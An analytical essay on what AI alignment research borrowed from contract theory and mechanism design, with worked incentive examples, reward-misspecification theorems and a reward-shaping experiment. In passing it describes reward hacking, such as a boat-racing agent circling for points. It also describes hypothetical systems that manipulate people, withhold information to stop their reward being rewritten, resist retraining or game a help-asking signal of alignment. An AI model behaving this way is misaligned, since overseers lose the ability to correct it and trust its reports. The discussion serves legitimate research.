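# What alignment research gained from mechanism design and contract theory

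## The economics that was borrowed and the problem it was borrowed for

Mechanism design and contract theory are neighbouring branches of economics. Both study which rules or payments would lead people who have their own interests, and know things others do not, to act as someone else would like. AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. Since about 2016, alignment researchers have borrowed concepts, models and a few theorems from these two branches. They reason that an engineer building an AI system, like an employer hiring a worker, hands over a task without being able to specify or check everything about how it gets done.

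Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. AI researchers use "agent" for any system that takes actions, even if no one has delegated a task to it, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

### One contract, worked through

Suppose a company hires a contractor for a single project. If the contractor works hard, the project succeeds with probability 0.8, and the work costs the contractor 2 in time and trouble. If the contractor takes it easy, the project succeeds with probability 0.4, at no cost to the contractor. Success is worth 12 to the company and failure is worth nothing. The company sees how the project turned out, but not how hard the contractor worked. It also cannot fine the contractor, a restriction economists call limited liability. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) credits the version of the model with this restriction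 to Sappington (1983). The company first commits to a contract, then the contractor chooses how hard to work, chance determines the outcome, and the company pays according to the outcome.

A flat fee gives the contractor no reason to work hard, because the contractor collects it either way. Suppose instead that the company pays an amount w on success and zero on failure. Hard work then brings the contractor 0.8w − 2 on average, and easy work brings 0.4w. The difference, 0.4w − 2, is positive when w is above 5 and zero when w is exactly 5. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) explains the convention that an agent facing such a tie does what the principal prefers, since a tiny extra payment would break the tie.

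With w at 5, the contractor expects 4 in pay and spends 2 in effort. The remaining 2 is the agency rent, because the contractor would have accepted a deal that left no surplus. The company expects to earn 0.8 × (12 − 5) = 5.6, compared with 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 if it offers no incentive.

| Arrangement | Effort | Contractor's expected gain | Company's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay tied to success | low | 0 | 4.8 |
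| 5 on success, 0 on failure | high | 2 | 5.6 |
| Company can see effort, pays 2 for hard work | high | 0 | 7.6 |
| Fines allowed: contractor gets 3 on success, pays 2 on failure | high | 0 | 7.6 |

The last two rows show where the rent comes from. Hard work creates 7.6 of value in total, and the company has to share it because it can neither watch the contractor nor impose a fine. If it could do either, it could keep all 7.6.

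The rent also causes waste. Hard work is worth its cost whenever success is worth more than 5, but a company that must pay 5 on success finds the incentive worthwhile only when success is worth more than 10. Between those values, the company accepts easy work even though both sides know that hard work would create more value than it costs. The incentive also costs more when the outcome reveals less about effort. If easy work succeeded with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, the company would have to offer 10 on success, and it would do better to give up on incentives altogether.

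The method is the same with more actions and outcomes. For each action, the principal uses a linear program to find the cheapest payments that make that action the agent's best response, then picks the action that leaves the principal the most after payment. In a three-outcome example from Dütting and colleagues' survey, outcomes are worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal, and the best contract pays 3 for the top outcome and nothing for the middle one. It leaves the principal an expected 3.5, compared with 3 under the best fixed share of the proceeds. Such finely tuned contracts depend on exact knowledge of every cost and probability, and small errors can make them perform badly. The survey also reports a 2015 result by Carroll that if the principal knows only some of the actions open to the agent, a fixed share gives the best worst-case payoff. Anyone training a system that may find actions nobody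 listed is in roughly that position.

### The economists' terms

The contractor's case is one of **moral hazard**, the problem that arises when the principal cannot observe what the agent does. In Holmstrom's *Lecture Slides* (2016), the outcome is effort plus noise, and the principal sees only the sum. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), written when Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström shared the economics prize, traces the problem to the combination of conflicting interests and imperfect measurement. Without either one the problem disappears, so if the contractor did not mind working hard, it would not matter that nobody was watching.

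**Adverse selection** arises when the principal does not know what kind of agent it faces. Suppose some contractors find hard work twice as tiresome as others do, at a cost of 4, and will work hard only if they are paid 10 on success. If the company cannot tell the two kinds apart and offers everyone 5 on success, these contractors coast and still collect 5 whenever the project succeeds, while the others work hard. The company earns 2.8 on average from each contractor who coasts, but would have earned 4.8 by paying that contractor nothing.

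An **incomplete contract** does not specify what should happen in every circumstance. Almost all real contracts are incomplete, for reasons that range from failure of imagination to the cost of drafting. In the mid-1980s, Hart and his co-authors worked out that where a contract cannot specify what to do, it has to assign the right to decide. Whoever holds that right has a stronger bargaining position later and so has more reason to invest now, which makes assigning decision rights an alternative to paying for performance.

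**Mechanism design** has a wider scope. Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand determines the outcome from those messages. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) gives the example of Erika, who might sell her piano to Peter. Each knows privately what the piano is worth to them. If both name a price and trade at the midpoint whenever Peter's is higher, Erika gains by overstating her value and Peter by understating his. Suppose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each bids by a simple linear rule. Even in the best equilibrium, they trade only when Peter values the piano at least 0.25 more than Erika does, so they miss some sales that would have benefited both.

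A mechanism is **incentive compatible** if each party does best by reporting truthfully and doing as asked. For a rule F that picks an outcome from everyone's reports, Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives the strict version of the truth-telling half as

u(F(θ, others), θ) ≥ u(F(θ′, others), θ),

where θ is what the participant really knows or wants, θ′ is any lie, and the inequality has to hold whatever the others report. In a contract the same phrase applies to actions: pay of 5 on success makes hard work incentive compatible for the contractor.

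By the **revelation principle**, which several economists arrived at between 1973 and 1979, a designer seeking the best achievable outcome need only search among mechanisms in which people report what they know and honesty is their best policy. The designer can convert any other mechanism into one of these by working out how each kind of participant would play it, then writing a rule that plays that way for them once they report. Lying would only make the rule play a strategy suited to someone else. The principle turns a search through every conceivable institution into a manageable calculation. It also makes it possible to prove that no mechanism can achieve a given outcome. For example, no honest mechanism that people join voluntarily completes every worthwhile piano sale, so no voluntary mechanism of any kind does. The principle assumes that participants find their best responses, which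 may not be true of language models.

Dütting and colleagues distinguish mechanism design, which gets people to report truthfully, from contract design, which gets them to exert effort.

### The engineers' problem

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. The **reward function** is the rule that assigns this number to each situation and action. The system's **policy** is its rule for choosing actions given what it observes. In modern systems, the parameters of a neural network determine the policy, and the training algorithm adjusts them so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

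Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models mostly estimate one. In **reinforcement learning from human feedback**, people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The developers then train the language model to raise its score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward is an estimate of particular people's judgments on particular samples. It can be wrong because the raters may prefer a bad answer or because the reward model may misjudge what they would prefer.

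**Reward misspecification** is the gap between the reward function and what the relevant people value. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored. The system learned to circle point-earning targets and never finished the race. The paper describes such misspecification as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and so treats it as a permanent condition of designing AI systems, as incompleteness is of drafting contracts.

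### What counts as the contract

AI researchers now use "contract" to mean three different things: the training reward, a payment, and the instructions given to a model when it is used. Much of the later disagreement comes from people using the word in different senses.

In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's analogy, the contract is the reward function used in training. The parallel is close in how the rule is written, since somebody writes it beforehand without foreseeing every case. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) develops the same reading mathematically. The reward model is the contract, the language model is the agent, and the best response includes an entropy term, which changes the optimal solution. The parallel is looser in how the rule affects the agent. A contractor responds to pay of 5 by weighing it against a cost of 2, and remains the same person after payday.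 In training, the algorithm uses the reward to change the system's parameters. The system cannot turn the offer down, and it faces no penalty for effort unless the engineers add one for, say, long answers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this difference, noting that human agents come with their own utility functions, whereas the designer sets the AI's goal, so the designer and the AI would seem to be on the same side. On their account, conflict arises when a system starts out with a reward function that differs from what people really want.

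Others mean a payment to a system that already has preferences, which is closest to the textbook meaning. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the hidden-action model to learning agents, with non-negative payments for each outcome. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the principal is itself a learning program. Over 3,000 episodes, it chose among 21 possible shares of the proceeds to offer an agent that worked on mathematics problems with two small models from Meta's Llama 3.2 family, and it settled on a share close to the theoretical optimum. The researchers had already trained the agent to best-respond and then frozen it, so the experiment shows that a principal can find the right share for an agent that responds to pay, but not whether language models do respond to pay. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's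 policy can act on it, and that this responsiveness should be measured instead of assumed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a more speculative case, in which people might have to pay a powerful system to accept a corrected reward function in place of its old one.

In part of this literature, the agent being paid is a company. Under pay-per-token pricing, a provider can serve a cheaper model than the customer thinks it is buying, and in 2024 Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen designed contracts to prevent this. The economics applies directly because the agent is an ordinary profit-seeking firm, but this work has little bearing on alignment.

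The contract can also be the instructions a user gives at deployment. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe systems meant to act on requests as general as making a million dollars on a retail website, and ask how such a system should fill gaps in its instructions and when it should defer to a person. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on both economics and the common law of agency, which has long dealt with people who act on another's behalf. Instructions are incomplete in the sense Hart's theory describes, but they offer no reward. Whatever leads a system to follow them comes from training, so models of hidden effort apply poorly to an instruction taken alone.

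Hadfield and Koh observe that most humans dislike work, while designers can in principle give AI agents reward functions that prevent shirking. How much this helps depends on what the contract is. If it is a payment, the contractor's rent disappears because the effort cost is zero. If it is the training reward, very little changes, because an agent can work hard at maximizing a reward that fails to capture what its designer wanted. If it is a set of instructions, a willing system can still guess wrong about what the user meant.

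LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, contrasts AI agents with human ones more sharply than the others do, arguing that an AI agent has only programmed values, not inherent ones, and that conflict arises because an objective cannot be specified completely. "Programmed" seems too strong for a trained system. Hadfield and Koh are more accurate in saying that AI agents are optimizers but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite a model fine-tuned to write insecure code that went on to suggest that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, which no one had written into a reward function. The textbook model does not cover an agent whose preferences are unknown even to the party that produced them, except perhaps as an extreme form of adverse selection.

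### How to judge the loan

A borrowed theory can at least supply a vocabulary. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that recent terms for scheming, an AI system's covert pursuit of its own goals, describe concepts that mechanism design had already defined. If so, using the older terms saves effort and points researchers to decades of results. It does not by itself change what anyone expects a system to do, and Hadfield and Koh explicitly resist the idea that relabelling existing economic models will suffice.

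Economics is more useful here when it supplies a prediction, and the most likely candidate is the multitask result of Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991). They showed that strong rewards for what can be measured draw effort away from what cannot, so that teachers paid by test scores neglect creativity. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this to AI systems that exploit flaws in their reward, and claims only the application as its contribution. Engineers had already seen such exploits, such as the boat that went in circles, without help from economics. The borrowed result counts as a prediction only if it tells them something they did not already expect, such as which unmeasured qualities will decline and by how much. The paper notes that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent in AI. This gives some reason to think such predictions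 are possible, since an employer rarely knows the measure so exactly.

There are also methods, which count if people use them to build or test systems, and guarantees, which are theorems that hold if the assumptions of their model hold. A guarantee carries over to a trained system only if the system comes close enough to meeting those assumptions, and even a small deviation can be too much. Suppose the contractor wrongly believes that easy work succeeds with probability 0.45, when the true figure is 0.4. Pay of 5 on success, which is optimal if the contractor is a perfect best-responder, no longer induces hard work. The company gets low effort but still pays for success, which leaves it with 2.8, when it would have had 4.8 by offering nothing.

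It also matters whether an AI result came from the economics or only acquired economic terms afterwards. Machine-learning researchers were already training systems on human comparisons in 2017, and a year later Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpreted the technique as a response to the limits on what rewards designers can specify. Their interpretation may be illuminating, but the technique did not come from it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls the two problems "closely related", which leaves the question open. A rough test is to remove the economic language and see whether the proof or experiment still holds up.

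Similar ideas are weak evidence that one field borrowed from another, as the history of mechanism design shows. Novikov describes a second tradition of mechanism design, which Vladimir Burkov began in Moscow in 1969 to study how a governing body plans and rewards the work of its subordinates. Its "fair play principle" corresponds to the revelation principle, but neither school cited the other in their early years.

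## Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A complete contingent contract is enforceable and specifies what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. If people could write such contracts, an agent would never gain by doing something the principal did not want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this ideal to reward functions and show how easily a contract falls short of it. For example, a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

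Economists ask which incomplete contract is best, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI researchers to ask the same about reward functions. To support the parallel, they list reasons why contracts have gaps and pair each with a reason why reward functions go wrong.

| Why a contract leaves something out | Counterpart in a reward function |
|---|---|
| The drafters cannot think of every circumstance | The designers overlook side effects |
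| More thinking and drafting would cost too much | More engineering would cost too much |
| Nobody can describe the circumstance clearly, or no court could verify it | No known technique can train a system on that reward |
| The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | The designers expect to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The designers expect a third party to fill the gap |
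| Someone gains by leaving the gap | Designers hide information from a system on purpose, or a system protects the reward it already has |

The comparison between contracts and reward functions is close on foresight and cost. It is looser on courts, because a court cannot enforce a term without evidence of what happened, whereas an engineer may see clearly what a system did and still have no way to turn a judgment of it into a training signal. On revision, the comparison raises the practical question of whether to release a system now with a crude reward or wait until the designers have learned enough to write a better one.

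Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that the last pair is the weakest, since designers do not bargain with machines over rewards. In one of their examples, which involves no conflict, engineers sometimes hide from a network which setting its data came from, so that what it learns will work in a new setting. The other example, which in 2018 was speculation about more advanced systems, is a system that predicts its reward will be rewritten and withholds information to prevent it.

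### The objection that there is no other party

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward function designers state may not be the one they intended. The system's goal may therefore conflict with what its designers want, even though they wrote it and the setting is, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield grant, "ultimately cooperative".

In theory, developers can override a system when its reward function diverges from what people value, but until they do, each side acts to serve its own function at the other's expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if its reward merely diverges in this way, as with the boat that circled for points. A strongly strategic system could rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people.

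This answers part of the objection. Calling the boat "strategic" stretches the word, because nothing in the system represented the designers or what they might do next. But some results in economics require only two differing objectives and strong optimization of one of them. Other results require an agent that foresees how the principal will respond and cares about keeping what it has, and a difference between objectives does not provide such an agent. The reply also assumes that a trained system pursues its reward, which is open to dispute.

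### Measured and unmeasured work

The multitask result, that rewarding measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work, belongs to the less demanding group. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses it to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

Suppose a mechanic has 10 hours to divide between repairs and careful diagnosis, and does not mind how they are divided. The garage's gain is the hours spent on repairs multiplied by the hours spent on diagnosis, since neither is worth anything without the other. On a flat wage, the mechanic splits the hours evenly, as the garage asks, and the gain is 5 × 5 = 25.

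The garage can count repairs but cannot observe the quality of a diagnosis. If it adds a bonus for repairs, the mechanic earns more for every hour moved from diagnosis to repairs, so all 10 hours go to repairs and the gain is 10 × 0 = 0. A bonus of a cent an hour does the same damage as one of a hundred dollars. The garage does better without the bonus, even though the repair count is accurate and free.

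The result depends on how the tasks combine and on whether they compete for the same time. If the garage's gain were the sum of the hours spent on repairs and diagnosis, it would gain 10 however the mechanic divided them, and it would lose only the bonus it paid. If the mechanic had 10 separate hours for each task, extra repairs would not take time from diagnosis.

The same numbers apply to a reward function with a missing feature. If the designers include repairs but leave out diagnosis, an optimizer puts all its effort into repairs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car, which designers can reward for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing but have trouble rewarding for making room for other drivers. They conclude that designers may need to weaken the reward for arriving quickly, or in some cases leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

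The flat wage is harder to translate. The mechanic splits the hours because the garage asked, but a system that receives the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn from. For a language model, the closest equivalent to the mechanic's ordinary willingness is the behaviour of the original model, which developers protect with a penalty for moving too far from it. Suppose the original model spends 3 hours on the measured task and 7 on the other, for a value of 21. Training then picks the number of measured hours, h, that maximizes

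b × h − (h − 3)²,

where b is the strength of the reward and the squared term is the penalty. The solution is h = 3 + b/2, up to the limit of 10.

| Strength of reward (b) | Hours on measured task | Hours on unmeasured task | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 14 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An incomplete reward therefore helps for a while and then does harm. The designers cannot find the turning point by watching performance on the measured task, because it keeps rising through the bottom row of the table.

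### How much harm an omission can do

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked how bad outcomes can get when a reward function omits things people care about. In their model, L attributes describe the world, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C rises with every attribute, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives the system a proxy objective that includes only J < L of the attributes, and the system changes the world step by step to make the proxy as high as possible.

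If this process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, so the process would not have settled.

Ending at the floor need not be a disaster. The main theorem gives the condition under which it is. Write U for the value people place on a state, and consider the states that are both feasible and worth at least u. The set

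{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact for every u if and only if any incomplete proxy can be pushed to ruin. "Compact" here means, loosely, that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. "Ruin" means that for any level u, however low, full optimization of the proxy ends at or below u, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This holds for every proxy that rises with the attributes it mentions, whatever algorithm the system uses.

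A case with two attributes shows what the condition does. Suppose the resource limit is x + y ≤ 0 and people value a state at −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each attribute has diminishing returns and each further loss of it hurts more. The world starts with x and y both at 0, for a value of −2. The proxy includes only x. When the system has moved to x = 3 and y = −3, the value is about −20, and at 10 and −10 it is about −22,000. If y cannot fall below −3, the value stops falling at about −20. If people instead valued x + y, each unit of x gained would make up for the unit of y lost, and the value would stay at 0.

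Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express diminishing returns through an attribute's "sensitivity", (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is the value of a little more of the attribute relative to the resources it uses. Their condition holds if each sensitivity falls to zero without ever rising as its attribute grows, U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and every attribute always uses at least some minimum of resources.

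"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100, so the best state has 5 of each, for a value of 20. Suppose the system starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and about 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, for a value of 17.6, and the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes the proxy, value can climb to 20, but it then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being reach zero. This is worse than the starting point but not catastrophic, because diversity and well-being can't go below zero in this example. The theorem's more alarming conclusion applies to attributes that can get much worse than they are now.

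An objective can also go badly wrong without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that gives a little reward for reaching a useful intermediate step. In its main example, an agent that goes on to the real goal collects a large reward but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. It therefore earns more on average by staying at the intermediate step. Designers often reward progress towards a goal, and a small error in doing so can cause this problem.

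#### The remedies and their price

One remedy is to make the system keep every attribute the proxy omits at its original level, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in value. The published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) include a good objection to this. If the environment contains a growing tree and the proxy omits its height, the system has to keep cutting the tree.

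Another remedy is to let a person inspect the world at regular intervals and then change the proxy or switch the system off. Inspection alone is not enough, because the system could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute between inspections for a tiny gain in the proxy. Without a further assumption, the only safe policy is to switch the system off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it gives up omitted attributes only to get more of those in the proxy. If the person always names the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the system moves slowly enough between inspections, value rises at every step.

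In the recommendation example, an attribute at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement start with sensitivities of 0.25, and diversity and well-being with about 0.07, so the person should put revenue and engagement in the proxy. They should stop the optimization when all four attributes reach 5 and the sensitivities are equal. Total utility is then 20, compared with 14.1 if the same proxy is optimized without stopping.

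Combining the remedies can lead to the best state in general. At each step, the person names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system trades one against the other while keeping all the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the combination needs the assumptions of both remedies and that each is hard to meet.

The referee who objected about the tree also pointed out that finding the most sensitive attributes requires the true utility function, and a designer who had that could simply give it to the system. So as a procedure, the remedy seems to assume the problem is already solved. A weaker version may still work, since people can often say what matters most to them right now without being able to write down everything they value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertainty about preferences to future work.

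Another referee thought that the main theorem relied heavily on the assumption that more of every attribute is always better, and restated it in words that made it sound nearly circular. The objection has some merit, since the theorem does not show that the world satisfies its condition, and whether it does is most of the substantive question. The theorem is useful because it separates cases where an omission does little harm from cases where it leads to total loss, a distinction that informal warnings tend to miss.

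The proof relies on a continuous function having a maximum on a compact set, and on the system always being able to trade an omitted attribute for a mentioned one. It contains no contract theory. Incomplete contracting may have suggested the question, but so could the computer scientist Stuart Russell's earlier warning that a system whose objective covers only some variables will often push the others to extremes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* places the theorem among arguments for limiting how hard a system optimizes, separately from the discussion of principals and agents.

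### Ownership, authority and signals

Hart's theory is about who should have the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. If the agent's decisions on these matters affect the joint profit more than the principal's do, the best arrangement may be to sell the firm to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield translate this as giving an AI system a reward based on the whole enterprise as well as its own narrow task. In their example, a system that tags photographs for a social network could also earn reward for the network's size, advertising revenue and staff recruitment, and lose reward for bad publicity. When a Google system labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, the error probably hurt the company on all of these counts, so a reward that covered them would have given the system some signal that the error mattered.

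A human who buys a firm keeps the whole profit, including the part that nobody thought to measure, whereas an AI system with a broader reward still gets only what its designers measured. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, a proxy that covers more attributes is still ruinous if it misses one that can fall far enough. Broader rewards probably do catch more mistakes, but comparing them to selling the firm makes them sound more complete than they are.

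The other three ideas concern strongly strategic systems, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe them as speculative. The first is about authority. In a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, a boss may have the formal right to decide but not know enough to use it. A subordinate who expects a well-informed boss to overrule them has less reason to investigate, so the boss may get better work by staying uninformed. This is a problem for AI oversight, because people need information to oversee a system, but having it may weaken the system's incentive to gather or share more. The off-switch game, which models whether a robot would let a person turn it off, can partly be read this way.

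Costly signalling goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. Suppose employers pay graduates 10 more than others, and the effort of earning a degree is equivalent to losing 6 in pay for able people and 12 for less able people. Only the able will study, so the degree reveals ability even if it teaches nothing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input could signal alignment in the same way, since a badly aligned system loses more when a person overrules it. They also note that a system could cheat by asking often where it already agrees with people and staying silent where it does not. A workable test would have to account for both what the system asks about and how often.

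The last idea is renegotiation. Designers might one day have to offer a powerful system something in exchange for giving up its original reward. That reward would then set the terms of the bargain, as a first contract does between people, so designers should choose it with later changes in mind. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite earlier researchers who doubted that anyone could design a powerful system that would neither resist such changes nor manipulate them. But a system uncertain about its reward might value human corrections as information.

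### The box-mover and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard these economic parallels as secondary. Their main proposal draws on a point legal scholars had long made to economists, that contracts work because of the institutions and norms around them.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" takes an example from a 2016 paper on AI accidents by Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns reward for each box. After deployment, someone puts a vase of water in its path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A person doing the same job for a fee per box, under a contract with no term about vases, would walk around it.

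The two arrangements are identical as written, but the person's contract also includes implied terms. Someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or damage their reputation, and will probably feel guilty or incompetent. Courts and customs supply these terms, and both parties know this when they make the agreement, so people are willing to sign contracts they know are incomplete. The implied terms also protect the worker, who can expect that nobody will demand the boxes if the employer has locked the door.

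Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that adding a rule about vases, or a general penalty for disturbing the room, would fail for the same reason that complete contracts do. The boxes may hold medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred to those patients, who believe that breaking it will make their recovery less likely. On their account, a system needs to be able to work out how the community around it would judge an action, whatever that community's norms are.

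Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish learning norms from learning preferences. A preference belongs to one person, while a norm is a pattern that a group maintains by sanctioning people who break it. A system could therefore know exactly what its user wants without knowing that the neighbours would be appalled. Besides knowing the norms, the system must give weight to disapproval. A court cannot usefully fine a robot, but people also punish themselves through guilt. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose an artificial version, in which the system incurs a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrongful.

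This seems the most original part of their paper, but they leave one difficulty unresolved. A predictor of disapproval is a learned estimate, so it will be wrong in unfamiliar cases, and a system that optimizes against it may find actions that it misjudges. The predictor then has gaps, as the reward did. The proposal is still an improvement if errors about norms are rarer or less harmful than gaps in a handwritten reward, which is a question for experiment. This has become easier to test because language models, unlike the box-moving robot, learn a great deal about norms from their training text.

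### Later frameworks

Researchers have since elaborated on the proposal more than they have tested it. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Hadfield, applies the incomplete-contract reading to language models and looks to social norms, welfare economics and contract law for ways to fill the gaps. It deliberately does not prescribe how to implement these ideas.

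Part of the formal analogy is strained. In this account, a user proposes a contract by writing a prompt, and the model implicitly accepts or rejects it. Rejection means that the model fails to converge on the desired output. But failing to learn something is not the same as turning down an offer, so the language of acceptance seems to add little.

Stanczak and colleagues are more useful on what has happened to the idea of norms. They report that several groups have collected datasets of social norms, but that the effect of these datasets on alignment remains underexplored. They also discuss constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its answers to fit a written list of principles, as a form of contractual alignment. The method has been tested, and it resembles what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield asked for because it uses general principles to judge cases that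 nobody listed. However, developers choose these principles, while the worker who avoids the vase consults norms that neither party wrote.

Stanczak and colleagues themselves warn against taking the contract metaphor too literally, because doing so leaves the developer to complete the contract and overlooks the people the system affects. They would rather treat the gaps as a chance for the public to help decide what models should optimize.

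Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, apply contract theory to organizations that adopt language models. An organization choosing a model faces adverse selection because it cannot see how well aligned the model is, and after deployment it faces moral hazard. Kaltenpoth and Müller classify existing techniques by the remedies economists propose for these problems. Benchmarks and adversarial attacks count as screening, in which the principal investigates the agent. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's properties, count as signalling, and checks on outputs count as monitoring.

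Their method is an analysis of published literature, which they describe as initial. It may serve as a checklist, but Spence's argument would have sharpened it. A degree is informative because less able people find it harder to earn, and writing a favourable model card may be no harder for the developer of a badly aligned model than for anyone else. Without that difference, the organization has to trust the developer's claims.

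### A method with tests

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* goes further by presenting an algorithm and experiments. It models alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then responds as well as it can. The leader provides the reward model, and the follower is the language model. The leader wants to maximize the user's utility, and the paper's main observation is that using that utility unchanged as the reward is usually not the best way to do so.

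A reward model that exaggerates a user's preferences can serve the user better than an accurate one, because training penalizes moving away from the original model. With this penalty, the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1. If the reward equals the user's utility, the neutral answer rises only to 23%, for an average utility of 1.23. If the reward model instead assigns 0 and 3, the neutral answer rises to 69% and average utility to 1.69.

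Exaggerating the rewards too much may make the model drift so far from the original that it produces incoherent text that still scores well. The researchers therefore limit the drift by capping the reward at a maximum, B. They then prove that the best capped reward gives B to answers above a threshold and 0 to answers below it, and that the right threshold equals the average utility the user receives. In the example, with B at 3, the threshold is 1.69. The neutral answer is worth 2 and the slanted one is worth 1, so the rewards of 3 and 0 were already optimal.

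To find the threshold for a real prompt, the algorithm samples 10 answers from the original model, scores them with a reward model and solves an equation by bisection. The sharp cut-off proved too sensitive in practice, so the algorithm smooths it. The shaped reward is then added to two existing methods that steer a model while it writes, without changing its parameters. ARGS scores candidate next words with the reward model, and controlled decoding trains a separate predictor of the eventual reward.

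Tests of the result used two prompt collections and two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3. The baselines were the original model, steering with the unshaped reward, and two simple ways of rescaling rewards, one based on the lowest and highest sampled values and the other on their mean and standard deviation. Average rewards with ARGS were as follows.

| Model and prompts | Original model | Unshaped reward | Lowest-to-highest rescaling | Mean-and-deviation rescaling | Stackelberg shaping |
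|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| Llama 3, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
| Llama 3, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.29 |

The shaped reward scored higher in every row, though usually by much less than the gain from steering itself. It also scored higher with controlled decoding on Qwen3, for example 3.37 against 3.10 on SHP. On Llama 3, controlled decoding did not beat the original model even without shaping, so the paper leaves out that combination. With ARGS, the extra computation took about 0.03 seconds for a 128-token response, compared with an average response time of 14 seconds.

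These scores come from the same kind of reward model that guided the answers, so they could miss the problem that the method is meant to avoid. As a check, GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts and rated the new method's answer as good as or better than the baseline's in about 67% to 70% of cases on average, depending on the baseline. In the weakest setting, the figure was 59%. Ties count in the method's favour, so two equally good methods would both score above 50%. The evidence supports a modest improvement on small models.

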